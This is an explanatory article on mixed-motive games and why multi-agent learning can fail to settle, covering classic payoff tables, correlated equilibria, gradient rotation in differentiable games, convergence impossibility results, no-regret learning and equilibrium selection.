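# Mixed-motive multi-agent problems: how partly conflicting interests make training and evaluation unreliable

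## Games in which interests partly conflict

In a mixed-motive game, decision-makers share some interests and conflict over others. Two firms negotiating a contract both lose if the talks collapse, but each wants better terms for itself. Trade, alliances and shared fisheries have the same structure, as do many of the settings in which software agents now interact. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the terms for describing these problems. Multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents train or act in a shared environment, has adopted many of these terms.

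The idea of mixed motives comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), Schelling argued that game theory had given good advice on pure conflict, with chess as the standard example, but much less on strikes, price wars, deterrence or manoeuvring in a traffic jam. He proposed treating pure conflict as one extreme and pure coordination, where the players win or lose together, as the other. Most situations fall between the two. The word "mixed" describes the relation between the players, who are both partners and rivals, though each may be clear about what it wants. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's economics prize, credits Schelling with showing that many familiar social interactions fit this description.

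In Schelling's example, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is zero-sum. The payoffs always add up to the same total, so whatever helps one hurts the other. If both win by getting off at the same station, whichever it is, the game is one of pure coordination. In the mixed case, both win only if they meet, but Holmes earns more at one station and Moriarty earns more at the other, so they both want to meet but disagree about where.

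A two-player game is mixed if the players rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders and at least one pair in the same order. If we plot each possible outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis, the points lie on a falling line in pure conflict and on a rising line in pure common interest.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the basic terms

The simplest way to describe a game is with a payoff table, which lists the players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. One player picks the row and the other picks the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

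| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs represent everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player's income. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that if the payoffs were only sums of money, a rational player might cooperate out of such concern.

A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. In a game played only once, players have nothing to observe before they act, so a policy is just a probability for each action. A player's co-players are the other players, whether allies or opponents, and its best response is the policy that earns it the most given what they do. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the best response whatever the co-player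 does, and game theorists call such a policy dominant.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Write πᵢ for the policy of player *i*, π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else, and Uᵢ for the expected payoff of player *i*. The condition is that for every player *i* and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, so long as players may randomise. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect.

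The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't explain how players would reach one, and reasoning alone may not be enough. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites 1984 results by Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce showing that players need not end up in a Nash equilibrium even if all of them are rational and know that all are rational. This holds even in some games that have only one equilibrium.

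An equilibrium can also be a poor outcome. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change can improve it for one player without harming another. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would prefer 3 to 1. The other outcomes in the table are all Pareto-optimal, but they are not all fair. The outcome of 5 and 0 qualifies because any change that helps the player with 0 leaves the other with less than 5. The sum of the payoffs, the simplest measure of social welfare, distinguishes the outcomes better. It is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for one-sided defection and 2 for mutual defection.

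Games like this one, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so, are social dilemmas. Not every mixed-motive game is one. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a football team. If the players care only about winning, their interests are identical. If the team pays each player a bonus per goal, the game becomes mixed-motive, because a striker may now shoot when passing would be better for the team, although the bonus is still roughly aligned with the team's interests. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, the game becomes a social dilemma, because the best move for each player is now the worst for the team.

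### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag takes both of them to bring down. Either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither action is dominant, because each hunter does best by matching the other's choice. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 3/4. Stag then earns 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average, the same as hare, so neither hunter can gain by changing strategy.

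The hunters agree on which outcome is best, so the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) classes the stag hunt as a "no-conflict" game. By Schelling's test it is still mixed, but barely, because if one hunter is going to be left hunting stag alone and get nothing, each would rather it were the other. Hunters may still choose hare because they doubt that the other will join them. Hare is worth 3 for certain, and stag is worth more only to a hunter who thinks the other will join with a probability above 3/4.

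Schelling saw the same structure in surprise attack. Two generals may both prefer peace and still go to war, because each suspects that the other is about to attack. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Schelling expected rational players with no uncertainty about each other to reach the peaceful equilibrium, though not all game theorists agree. He thought, however, that a little nervousness could spread between the players and destroy that equilibrium.

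### Bach or Stravinsky

Two people want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach, the other Stravinsky, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This is the last version of Holmes and Moriarty with numbers filled in. Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both Nash equilibria. Each player would follow the other if it knew where the other was going, so trust is not the issue. Their interests conflict over which equilibrium to reach. Both equilibria are Pareto-optimal, so Pareto-optimality cannot settle the conflict. A game poses a bargaining problem when it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players' preferences over them conflict.

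This game again has an equilibrium in random choices, in which each player goes to its own favourite concert with probability 2/3. The players then miss each other five times in nine, and each earns 2/3 on average, which is less than it would get if both went to the concert it likes less.

The players do much better if they share a coin flip, both going to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. Each then earns 1.5 on average, and neither wants to ignore the coin, since that would mean an evening alone. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator or other shared source of randomness recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by deviating while the others follow their recommendations. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each player's recommendation carries no information about the others'.

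Keeping the signals private can help. Albrecht and colleagues show this with Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each either stays on course or leaves the road. If both stay, they get 0 each. If only one stays, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both leave, they get 6 each. A mediator picks at random, with equal probability, among "both leave", "only the first stays" and "only the second stays", and tells each driver only its own part. A driver told to leave knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to stay or to leave. Leaving is then worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average and staying (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5, so the driver leaves. A driver told to stay knows that the other will leave, so it stays and gets 7. Each driver gets 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise independently. Signals don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because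 a player does better by defecting whatever it hears.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are the easy case

Much of the early success of game-playing programs came in backgammon, chess and Go, which are all two-player zero-sum games. In such games, all equilibria have the same value, and combining the players' policies from different equilibria gives another equilibrium. Neither property holds in general for mixed-motive games.

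Both follow from a short argument. Let u(x, y) be the row player's expected payoff when row uses policy x and column uses policy y. Row tries to maximize u and column tries to minimize it. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both Nash equilibria.

1. Since x is a best response to y, u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y).
2. Since y′ is column's best response to x′, and column wants a low number, u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).
3. So the first equilibrium is worth at least as much to row as the second. Exchanging the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, and hence all three quantities are equal. Their common size is the value of the game.
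4. Row cannot get more than this value against y, and column cannot push row below it against x′. The combination (x′, y) is therefore an equilibrium too.

Two-player zero-sum games are convenient for an agent's designer because a policy from any equilibrium guarantees at least the value of the game, on average, against every opponent, however that opponent was trained. The policy may not punish a weak opponent as hard as it could. For a single payoff table, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds such a policy. The guarantee also gives exploitability, the amount that players could gain by each switching alone to a best response, its clear meaning in these games.

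Both properties fail in the stag hunt. The stag equilibrium is worth 4 to each player and the hare equilibrium 3, so the game has no single value. If the row player takes its policy from the stag equilibrium and the column player takes its policy from the hare equilibrium, the row player gets 0, which is less than it gets in either equilibrium. It would do better by switching to hare, so the combination is not an equilibrium. Examining the row player alone would reveal no mistake, because it played its part of the best equilibrium in the game.

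A cautious player can still choose the policy whose worst case is best. In a two-player zero-sum game, the player gives up nothing by doing this, because the cautious policy is an equilibrium policy. In mixed-motive games, it can lead to a much lower payoff than the player could have had. The cautious policy guarantees 3 in the stag hunt, where 4 is possible, and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. In Bach or Stravinsky it guarantees 2/3, although a player who joins the other at their less favoured concert gets 1.

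Being predictable can also help a player when interests partly coincide. Schelling imagines naming one card from a pack of fifty-two while someone else tries to guess it. If the namer wants the guess to fail, choosing at random limits the guesser to a 1 in 52 chance. If both want the guess to succeed, choosing at random is the one method certain to make cooperation useless, so they must look for a card that each expects the other to find obvious. Hints, promises and threats matter in games with partly shared interests, whereas a player in a two-player zero-sum game can make them irrelevant by randomising correctly.

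### Zero-sum games with more than two players

None of the convenient properties of two-player zero-sum games carries over to games with three players, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. For example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The original two players face the same choices and payoffs, so they will still defect.

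When the third player can act, alliances appear. In one example, three players, A, B and C, each name one of the others. If two of them name each other, each of the pair gains 1 and the player left out loses 2. Otherwise everyone gets 0. The payoffs always sum to zero, but A and B still have a common interest in naming each other. Whenever two players name each other, the result is an equilibrium, whatever the third does. These equilibria are worth 1, 1 or −2 to A, depending on who is in the pair, so the game has no single equilibrium value for A. Strategies taken from different equilibria also may not form an equilibrium together. If A names B, B names C, and C names A, nobody has an ally, and any one of them would gain by switching to the player who named it.

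The board game Diplomacy is a large-scale example of this problem. Seven European powers fight for territory, and the players negotiate between moves. One power can gain only if another loses, but the rest need not lose, so two neighbours can both profit by attacking a third. Each must then worry about when the other will change sides, because the rules don't assign players to teams. Games between two fixed teams are simpler. Schelling describes an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz with two teams of three, in which all six people shared one telephone line and nobody could agree on a code in advance. The two teams were in pure conflict, while the members of each team faced a pure coordination problem.

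### Games over time and agents that learn

A payoff table describes a single encounter. Most tasks for artificial agents go on for many steps, and each step changes the situation. The standard model for this is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of:

- a set of states, which describe the situation at a given moment;
- a set of actions for each player;
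- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
- a reward function for each player, which gives its payoff at each step.

Albrecht and colleagues suggest picturing each state as its own payoff table. The players' joint choice determines their rewards and the probability of each table coming next. Each player tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Best response, Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimality are defined as before, with expected return replacing payoff. In many tasks the players see only part of the state, so each player's policy has to depend on the history of its observations.

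Changing the rewards can change what kind of game is played in the same world. One of the textbook's running examples is a grid on which robots collect apples, some of which take two robots to lift. If every robot earns a point whenever any robot collects an apple, the game is fully cooperative. If only the robots that lift the apple earn the point, the game is mixed-motive, because the robots need one another for the heavy apples but compete for the light ones.

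A repeated game is a Markov game with a single state, so the players face the same payoff table in every round. Policies can react to earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, tit-for-tat cooperates if the other player cooperated in the previous round and defects if it defected. Repetition can make lasting cooperation an equilibrium, but it can also make a vast number of other outcomes equilibria.

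Agents usually must learn their policies without knowing the rules. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to raise its expected return. One widely used method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent moves the estimate slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Other methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. Q-learning provably converges to the right values with a single agent and a fixed environment, under suitable conditions on the size of the updates.

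The simplest way to apply reinforcement learning to many agents is independent learning. Each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment, which keeps changing as they learn. The opposite approach is to train one central policy that chooses every agent's actions, which is sound in principle for a team with a single shared reward. When interests conflict, the designer must first combine several rewards into one number. Adding them up is a natural choice if the aim is social welfare, but Albrecht and colleagues warn that if the aim is an equilibrium, there may be no way of combining the rewards that leads to one.

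Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with partners that trained alongside it. In the strictest form, a single policy plays against itself and learns to exploit its own weaknesses and then to remove them. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached champion level at backgammon this way in the 1990s. Cross-play means testing separately trained agents together. It tests what Du and colleagues describe as cooperation with novel partners, which the agent never encountered in training and which may not share its goals.

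The same agents can do well in one of the two tests and badly in the other. Suppose one pair learns Bach or Stravinsky together and settles on Bach, while a second pair settles on Stravinsky. In self-play, each pair scores a total of 3, the most the table allows. If the pairs swap column players, both new pairs score 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, the same swap would not change any player's expected payoff if both pairs had reached equilibrium.

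## Why learning together may never settle

Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires a fixed environment. Independent learners don't have one, because their co-players are learning too. An action that earned 5 last week may earn 1 this week, even though the rules haven't changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

Learning together may never settle because each player's co-players are learning too. If a co-player keeps to one policy, even a random one, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and any reasonable learning algorithm ends up at a best response, as Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. But suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to the best response to the other's last move. Each switch makes the other player's current move a losing one, so the other player switches next. If the first player starts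 with rock and the second with scissors, the second switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors and the first to rock. After six switches they are back where they began, and the cycle repeats forever.

### Learning as motion

Training changes a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, a little at a time, rather than switching the agent straight to a best response. Each agent has a loss, which here is its payoff with the sign reversed. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. With only one loss, repeating this step is like walking downhill, and under broad conditions it leads to a local minimum.

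With two agents there are two losses, and each agent controls only its own parameters. Let the agents control one number each, x and y, and have losses ℓ₁(x, y) and ℓ₂(x, y). Put each agent's gradient with respect to its own number into one vector:

ξ(x, y) = (∂ℓ₁/∂x, ∂ℓ₂/∂y).

When both agents learn at once, each step moves the point (x, y) to (x, y) − ηξ(x, y), where η is the learning rate. This gives a vector field, with an arrow at every point showing the next step. In general, no single function decreases along all the arrows, so there is no reason to expect learning to settle.

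The second derivatives describe how the arrows change from place to place, and they form the Jacobian matrix J, with rows (∂²ℓ₁/∂x², ∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y) and (∂²ℓ₂/∂x∂y, ∂²ℓ₂/∂y²). The off-diagonal entries represent non-stationarity, since they measure how much one agent's gradient shifts when the other agent moves. Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(J − Jᵀ), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) used this split to sort games by how gradient learning behaves in them, and *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) developed the theory further.

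If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. Agents that each descend their own loss then together descend a single function φ, called the potential. With small enough steps, learning that converges typically ends at a local minimum of φ. Agents with identical losses are the obvious case, but potential games can also involve a lot of conflict. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken are all potential games. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can assign 0 to mutual cooperation, 2 to one-sided defection and 3 to mutual defection. Whenever one player switches from cooperating to defecting, this number rises by exactly what that player gains. Gradient learning therefore settles at mutual defection. Learning also reaches an equilibrium in the other three games, but which one it reaches is an open question.

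If S is zero everywhere, the game is called Hamiltonian, a term from classical mechanics. For example, if ℓ₁ = xy and ℓ₂ = −xy, then ξ = (y, −x), which is always at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y). With infinitely small steps, the agents would circle the origin at a constant distance, much as a frictionless system keeps its energy. But real steps have a length, so a step at right angles to that line ends slightly farther from the origin. Each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), so the agents spiral outwards at any learning rate η.

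Circling occurs only when a move by one agent changes the other's incentives and the other's response then pushes back. Conflict alone is not enough. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a zero-sum game with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²), where neither agent's gradient depends on what the other does. That game has a potential, so nothing rotates, although the second agent's number grows without limit.

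### A game with some of each

Most games combine both parts. Consider the losses

ℓ₁ = 0.05x² + xy and ℓ₂ = 0.05y² − xy.

The xy terms are pure conflict, while the squared terms give each agent a mild reason to stay near zero. The losses don't add up to a constant, so the game is mixed-motive. Differentiating gives ξ = (0.1x + y, 0.1y − x), which is zero only at the origin. The symmetric part of the Jacobian has 0.1 in both diagonal entries and pulls the agents towards the origin. The antisymmetric part has 1 and −1 off the diagonal and rotates the agents around the origin, with ten times the strength of the pull.

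One step of learning takes (x, y) to ((1 − 0.1η)x − ηy, (1 − 0.1η)y + ηx). When we square and add, the cross terms cancel, and the new squared distance from the origin is

(1 − 0.2η + 1.01η²)(x² + y²).

The pull contributes −0.2η, and the turning contributes most of the 1.01η². The distance shrinks when 1.01η² is smaller than 0.2η, so when the learning rate is below 0.2/1.01, or about 0.198. Above that rate, every step takes the agents further away. The two runs below start from (1, 0).

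| Steps taken | Position at rate 0.1 | Distance at rate 0.1 | Position at rate 0.3 | Distance at rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.990, 0.100) | 0.995 | (0.970, 0.300) | 1.015 |
| 2 | (0.970, 0.198) | 0.990 | (0.851, 0.582) | 1.031 |
| 100 | | 0.61 | | 4.6 |
| 500 | | 0.083 | | about 2,000 |

A rate of 0.1 is close to the best possible, but it removes only half a per cent of the remaining distance per step, while the agents make a full lap about every 62 steps. Without the xy terms, either agent could use any rate below 20, and a rate of 10 would reach the minimum in one step. The xy terms cut the usable range about a hundredfold. An engineer who tuned each agent alone would find no problem with a rate of 1, but when the agents learn together, that rate increases the distance by about a third per step.

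The loss curves would not clearly show divergence either, because the first agent's loss rises and falls twice on each lap whether the spiral is shrinking or growing. Letcher and colleagues point out more generally that, without a single objective, there is no obvious way to measure progress. They also ran this game with both losses multiplied by ten, which divides the critical rate by ten. Gradient descent converged extremely slowly at a learning rate of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1.

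### Correcting the rotation

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called symplectic gradient adjustment, which replaces ξ with ξ + λAᵀξ, where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the purely circling game, Aᵀξ equals (x, y), so subtracting it moves the agents straight towards the origin. In a potential game, A is zero, so there is no correction. In the worked example with λ = 1, the adjusted vector is (1.1x + 0.9y, 1.1y − 0.9x). Its inward pull is slightly stronger than its turning, and at a rate of 0.3, where plain descent diverged, the distance to the origin falls by 28% per step.

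In tests by Letcher and colleagues, the symplectic method converged at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.032, and began to overshoot only at 0.1. They also compared it with optimistic mirror descent, which adjusts each step by how much the gradient has changed since the last step. On a small zero-sum game, the optimistic method was faster at its best learning rate but diverged outside the range from 0.3 to 1.2, while the symplectic method worked over a much wider range.

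A fixed point is a point where ξ is zero, so learning stops. Letcher and colleagues call it stable if J is invertible and S does not push outwards in any direction. They prove that the adjusted learners converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it and both λ and the learning rate are small enough. A positive λ can draw the learners into a fixed point they should leave if that point repels weakly and the rotation around it is strong, so the method includes a test for choosing the sign of λ.

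A stable fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium, even a local one. Suppose one agent controls x and has loss x³ + xy, while the other controls y and has loss −xy. The origin is stable, yet the first agent could lower its loss by moving x slightly below zero while y stays at 0. A Nash equilibrium can also be unstable. If both agents have loss xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can change the loss alone. But the loss falls if x and y move in opposite directions, and after almost any small disturbance, gradient descent moves away from the origin.

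The method is a tool for one designer who controls the whole system, which also limits its use for agents with different owners. The correction uses information about how every agent's gradient responds to every other agent's parameters, and it may raise an agent's own loss. Letcher and colleagues accept this because they have in mind systems such as image generators trained against a critic, where "the players are but a means to an end". Two competing firms would have little reason to use such an update, and neither could normally see the other's losses.

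### The impossibility theorem

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no learning rule can converge in every game, under a precise and fairly strict definition of convergence.

Their theorem covers any rule that determines the players' next mixed strategies (their probabilities for each action) from their current ones, in steps or in continuous time. The rule must be deterministic and continuous, and it must leave the strategies unchanged at every Nash equilibrium. The players need not act selfishly, and the rule may use full knowledge of everyone's payoffs. To count as convergent, the rule must have a Lyapunov function, which is a score that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and takes the same value at any two equilibria joined by a continuous path of equilibria.

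The counterexample is a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact ties between payoffs. For instance, if the column player plays Left, the row player gets 1 from both Top and Bottom, and any mixture of the two is part of an equilibrium. These equilibria form a line segment, and six such segments join end to end into a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies. A convergent rule would have to move every point in that space continuously into a thin tube around the loop while keeping the loop fixed. The space has no holes but the tube has one through its middle, and such a motion cannot create a hole, so no convergent rule exists.

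The counterexample relies on exact ties, which almost never occur in games with randomly chosen payoffs. Milionis and colleagues extend it to games without ties by using approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than some small amount ε by switching. For a small enough ε, the approximate equilibria of this game still form a thickened ring. The same is true of every game whose payoffs are close enough to these, and most of those games have no exact ties. The earlier preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), puts the limit for ε at about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The extension to approximate equilibria needs the stronger assumption that the rule also stands still at every approximate equilibrium.

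The theorem does not cover rules that use chance. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the game. The theorem covers rules with memory only under further assumptions. Most reinforcement learning agents explore at random, so the theorem applies only to idealised versions of them.

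### The cost of computing a step

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) later noted, in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, that the theorem rules out only the strictest kind of convergence. A trivial rule meets the weaker requirement that play end at some Nash equilibrium from every starting point. It picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, but someone must find that equilibrium first. Computing a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as every problem in a class called PPAD, and computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm solves all of those problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

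Biggar and colleagues show that, unless Nash equilibria are easier to compute than is generally believed, no program can quickly give the direction of each step under the straight-line rule without already knowing the equilibrium. They give a fast algorithm that finds any Nash equilibrium lying on a given line. With a fast program for the rule, one could compute a single step, extend it into a line and search that line, and so find an equilibrium quickly. They also construct a more elaborate convergent rule, which divides the strategy space into regions with an equilibrium in each, and show that a fast program for it would have similarly implausible consequences. The same is true of any convergent rule that comes with a quickly computable score of its progress.

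We don't yet know whether every convergent rule needs this much computation. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule converges to Nash equilibria in all games and each step takes little computation, then every problem in PPAD is easy to solve, even if the rule needs exponentially many steps. They also give evidence that the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it, will not settle the conjecture. If they are right, any practical deterministic rule without memory will fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium in some games, because a practical rule can't use much computation at each step.

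### Typical games

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) examines how common failure is for a simple learning rule among games without ties that have a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises. In each round, every player independently either switches to its best response to the others' last actions, with some fixed probability, or repeats its own last action. Hart and Mas-Colell had already shown that no rule succeeds in every such game if players know only their own preferences and the last round of play. Johnston and colleagues prove that their rule succeeds in all but a small fraction of these games, and that the fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

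This is because, in most of these games, players can get from any combination of actions to any pure equilibrium by switching to best responses one player at a time. Players who move at random times will eventually follow such a path to an equilibrium and stay there.

This limits the pessimistic results, but it gives a designer little reassurance. The proof requires many players relative to the number of actions each one has, and it gives no bound on how long convergence takes. When there are many players, about 37% of randomly chosen games have no pure equilibrium and so fall outside the result. More importantly, a "typical" game here is one with randomly drawn preferences, whereas markets and road networks have structure that may help or hinder learning. Potential games, where learning behaves best, are vanishingly rare among random games, but a designer can build one by giving all the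 agents the same reward.

### What holds on average

Another guarantee covers every finite game, but its goal is weaker. An agent's regret is how much more per round the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the co-players. A no-regret algorithm drives regret to zero or below, whatever the co-players do. One example is exponential weights, which gives higher probability to actions that would have done better so far. Hartline bounds its expected regret per round by 2h√(ln k / n), for k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h. With ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.03. The agent needs to know only what each of its own actions would have earned, not the co-players' payoffs.

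If all players have no regret, the record of their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this looser version of the correlated equilibrium, each player must prefer following the mediator to committing in advance to one fixed action, but may wish to deviate after hearing its recommendation. To see why, suppose the mediator picks a past round at random and recommends what each player did in it. Having no regret then means exactly that no fixed action would have been better. Newer algorithms reach this equilibrium faster. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) bounds the total regret of a variant of exponential weights by an amount that does not depend on the number of rounds.

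The guarantee concerns the record of play as a whole, so players can satisfy it without ever settling on fixed actions. Hartline's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 to both players. The six-step cycle described earlier satisfies the guarantee, even though the players change their actions forever. Because they never tie, each earns 0 on average, which is better than the −2 they would average in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where both choose at random. Behaviour can be worse in other games. Milionis and colleagues cite results in which play is formally chaotic even though its averages satisfy the guarantee.

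Regret also leaves out how co-players would have reacted. Suppose an agent always defects against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After the first round, it earns 1 per round. Cooperating against the same sequence of defections would have earned 0, so the agent has no regret, even though it would have earned 3 per round by cooperating from the start. A co-player can exploit this omission. Hartline describes a game in which a player who commits to a fixed strategy can earn at most 0 against a learner that responds optimally. The same player earns about 1 per round against exponential weights by playing one action for half the game and then switching, because the learner still relies on payoff totals from the first half. Algorithms with no swap regret, a stricter standard, resist this exploitation. They compare each action separately with what the agent could have played in its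 place, and when all players use them, average play is a full correlated equilibrium.

Averages are much more useful in two-player zero-sum games, where each player's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium strategy. A designer can therefore deploy the average and ignore the cycling. Researchers have also found methods whose latest strategies converge, not just their averages, but most of that work concerns zero-sum games, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026). In a mixed-motive game, averaging can destroy the coordination that agents have learned. Suppose two learners in Bach or Stravinsky come to alternate between the concerts, always going together. Each earns 1.5 on average and has no regret. Each agent's average policy is to choose either concert half the time. If the designer deploys those averages, the agents will miss each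 other on half the evenings, on average, and earn 0.75 each. Either one would then do better by always going to its own favourite.

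## Which equilibrium learners end up in

A proof of convergence guarantees only that learning ends at some equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for example, gradient learners may settle on either stag or hare. Each equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. The size of each basin determines how often a randomly initialised run ends at that equilibrium.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

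In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two ways of ranking equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if no player does worse in it and at least one does better. Stag payoff-dominates hare because each hunter gets 4 instead of 3.

Risk dominance compares what players lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. A hunter who deviates from the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, while one who deviates from the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses risk-dominates the other. Here that is hare, with 3 × 3 = 9 against 1 × 1 = 1 for stag. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher expected payoff when the co-player is equally likely to take either action. Stag then has an expected payoff of 2 and hare 3, and stag is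 better only if the co-player hunts stag with probability above 3/4.

The same threshold separates the basins of attraction in a large population whose members meet at random and gradually switch to whichever action earns more. If fewer than three quarters hunt stag at the start, hare earns more and spreads to everyone. Hare's basin therefore covers three quarters of the possible starting points.

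Two separate learners reach stag even less often. Suppose they hunt stag with probabilities p and q, whose starting values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The first learner's expected payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), so its gradient with respect to p is 4q − 3. The second's gradient with respect to q is 4p − 3. As both learners follow their gradients, the difference between p and q shrinks while their sum moves away from 3/2. They reach stag only if the sum starts above 3/2, as it does for one eighth of the starting points.

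Tang, Yu and colleagues proved a general upper limit on this chance in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021). For the payoffs here, the limit is 7/16, because their argument rules out only the starts where both learners are below 3/4. They also ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on riskier stag hunts in which a lone stag hunter received between −5 and −100. In ten runs of each version, the agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

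### Repetition adds equilibria

The folk theorem describes how many equilibria repetition can create. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff its co-players can force on it when it plays its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it on average by varying which cell of the table they play. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, every feasible combination that gives each player more than its minmax value is the average payoff of some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

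Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that the folk theorem always holds for two players who discount the future. With more players it needs a further condition, because the punishers may suffer too and need a reason to carry out the punishment. Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games* that a punisher whose payoffs are identical to the offender's can't be given such a reason.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one of these combinations is 3 for each player. Another is 1.5 for one player and 4 for the other, which they get if the first always cooperates and the second alternates between cooperating and defecting.

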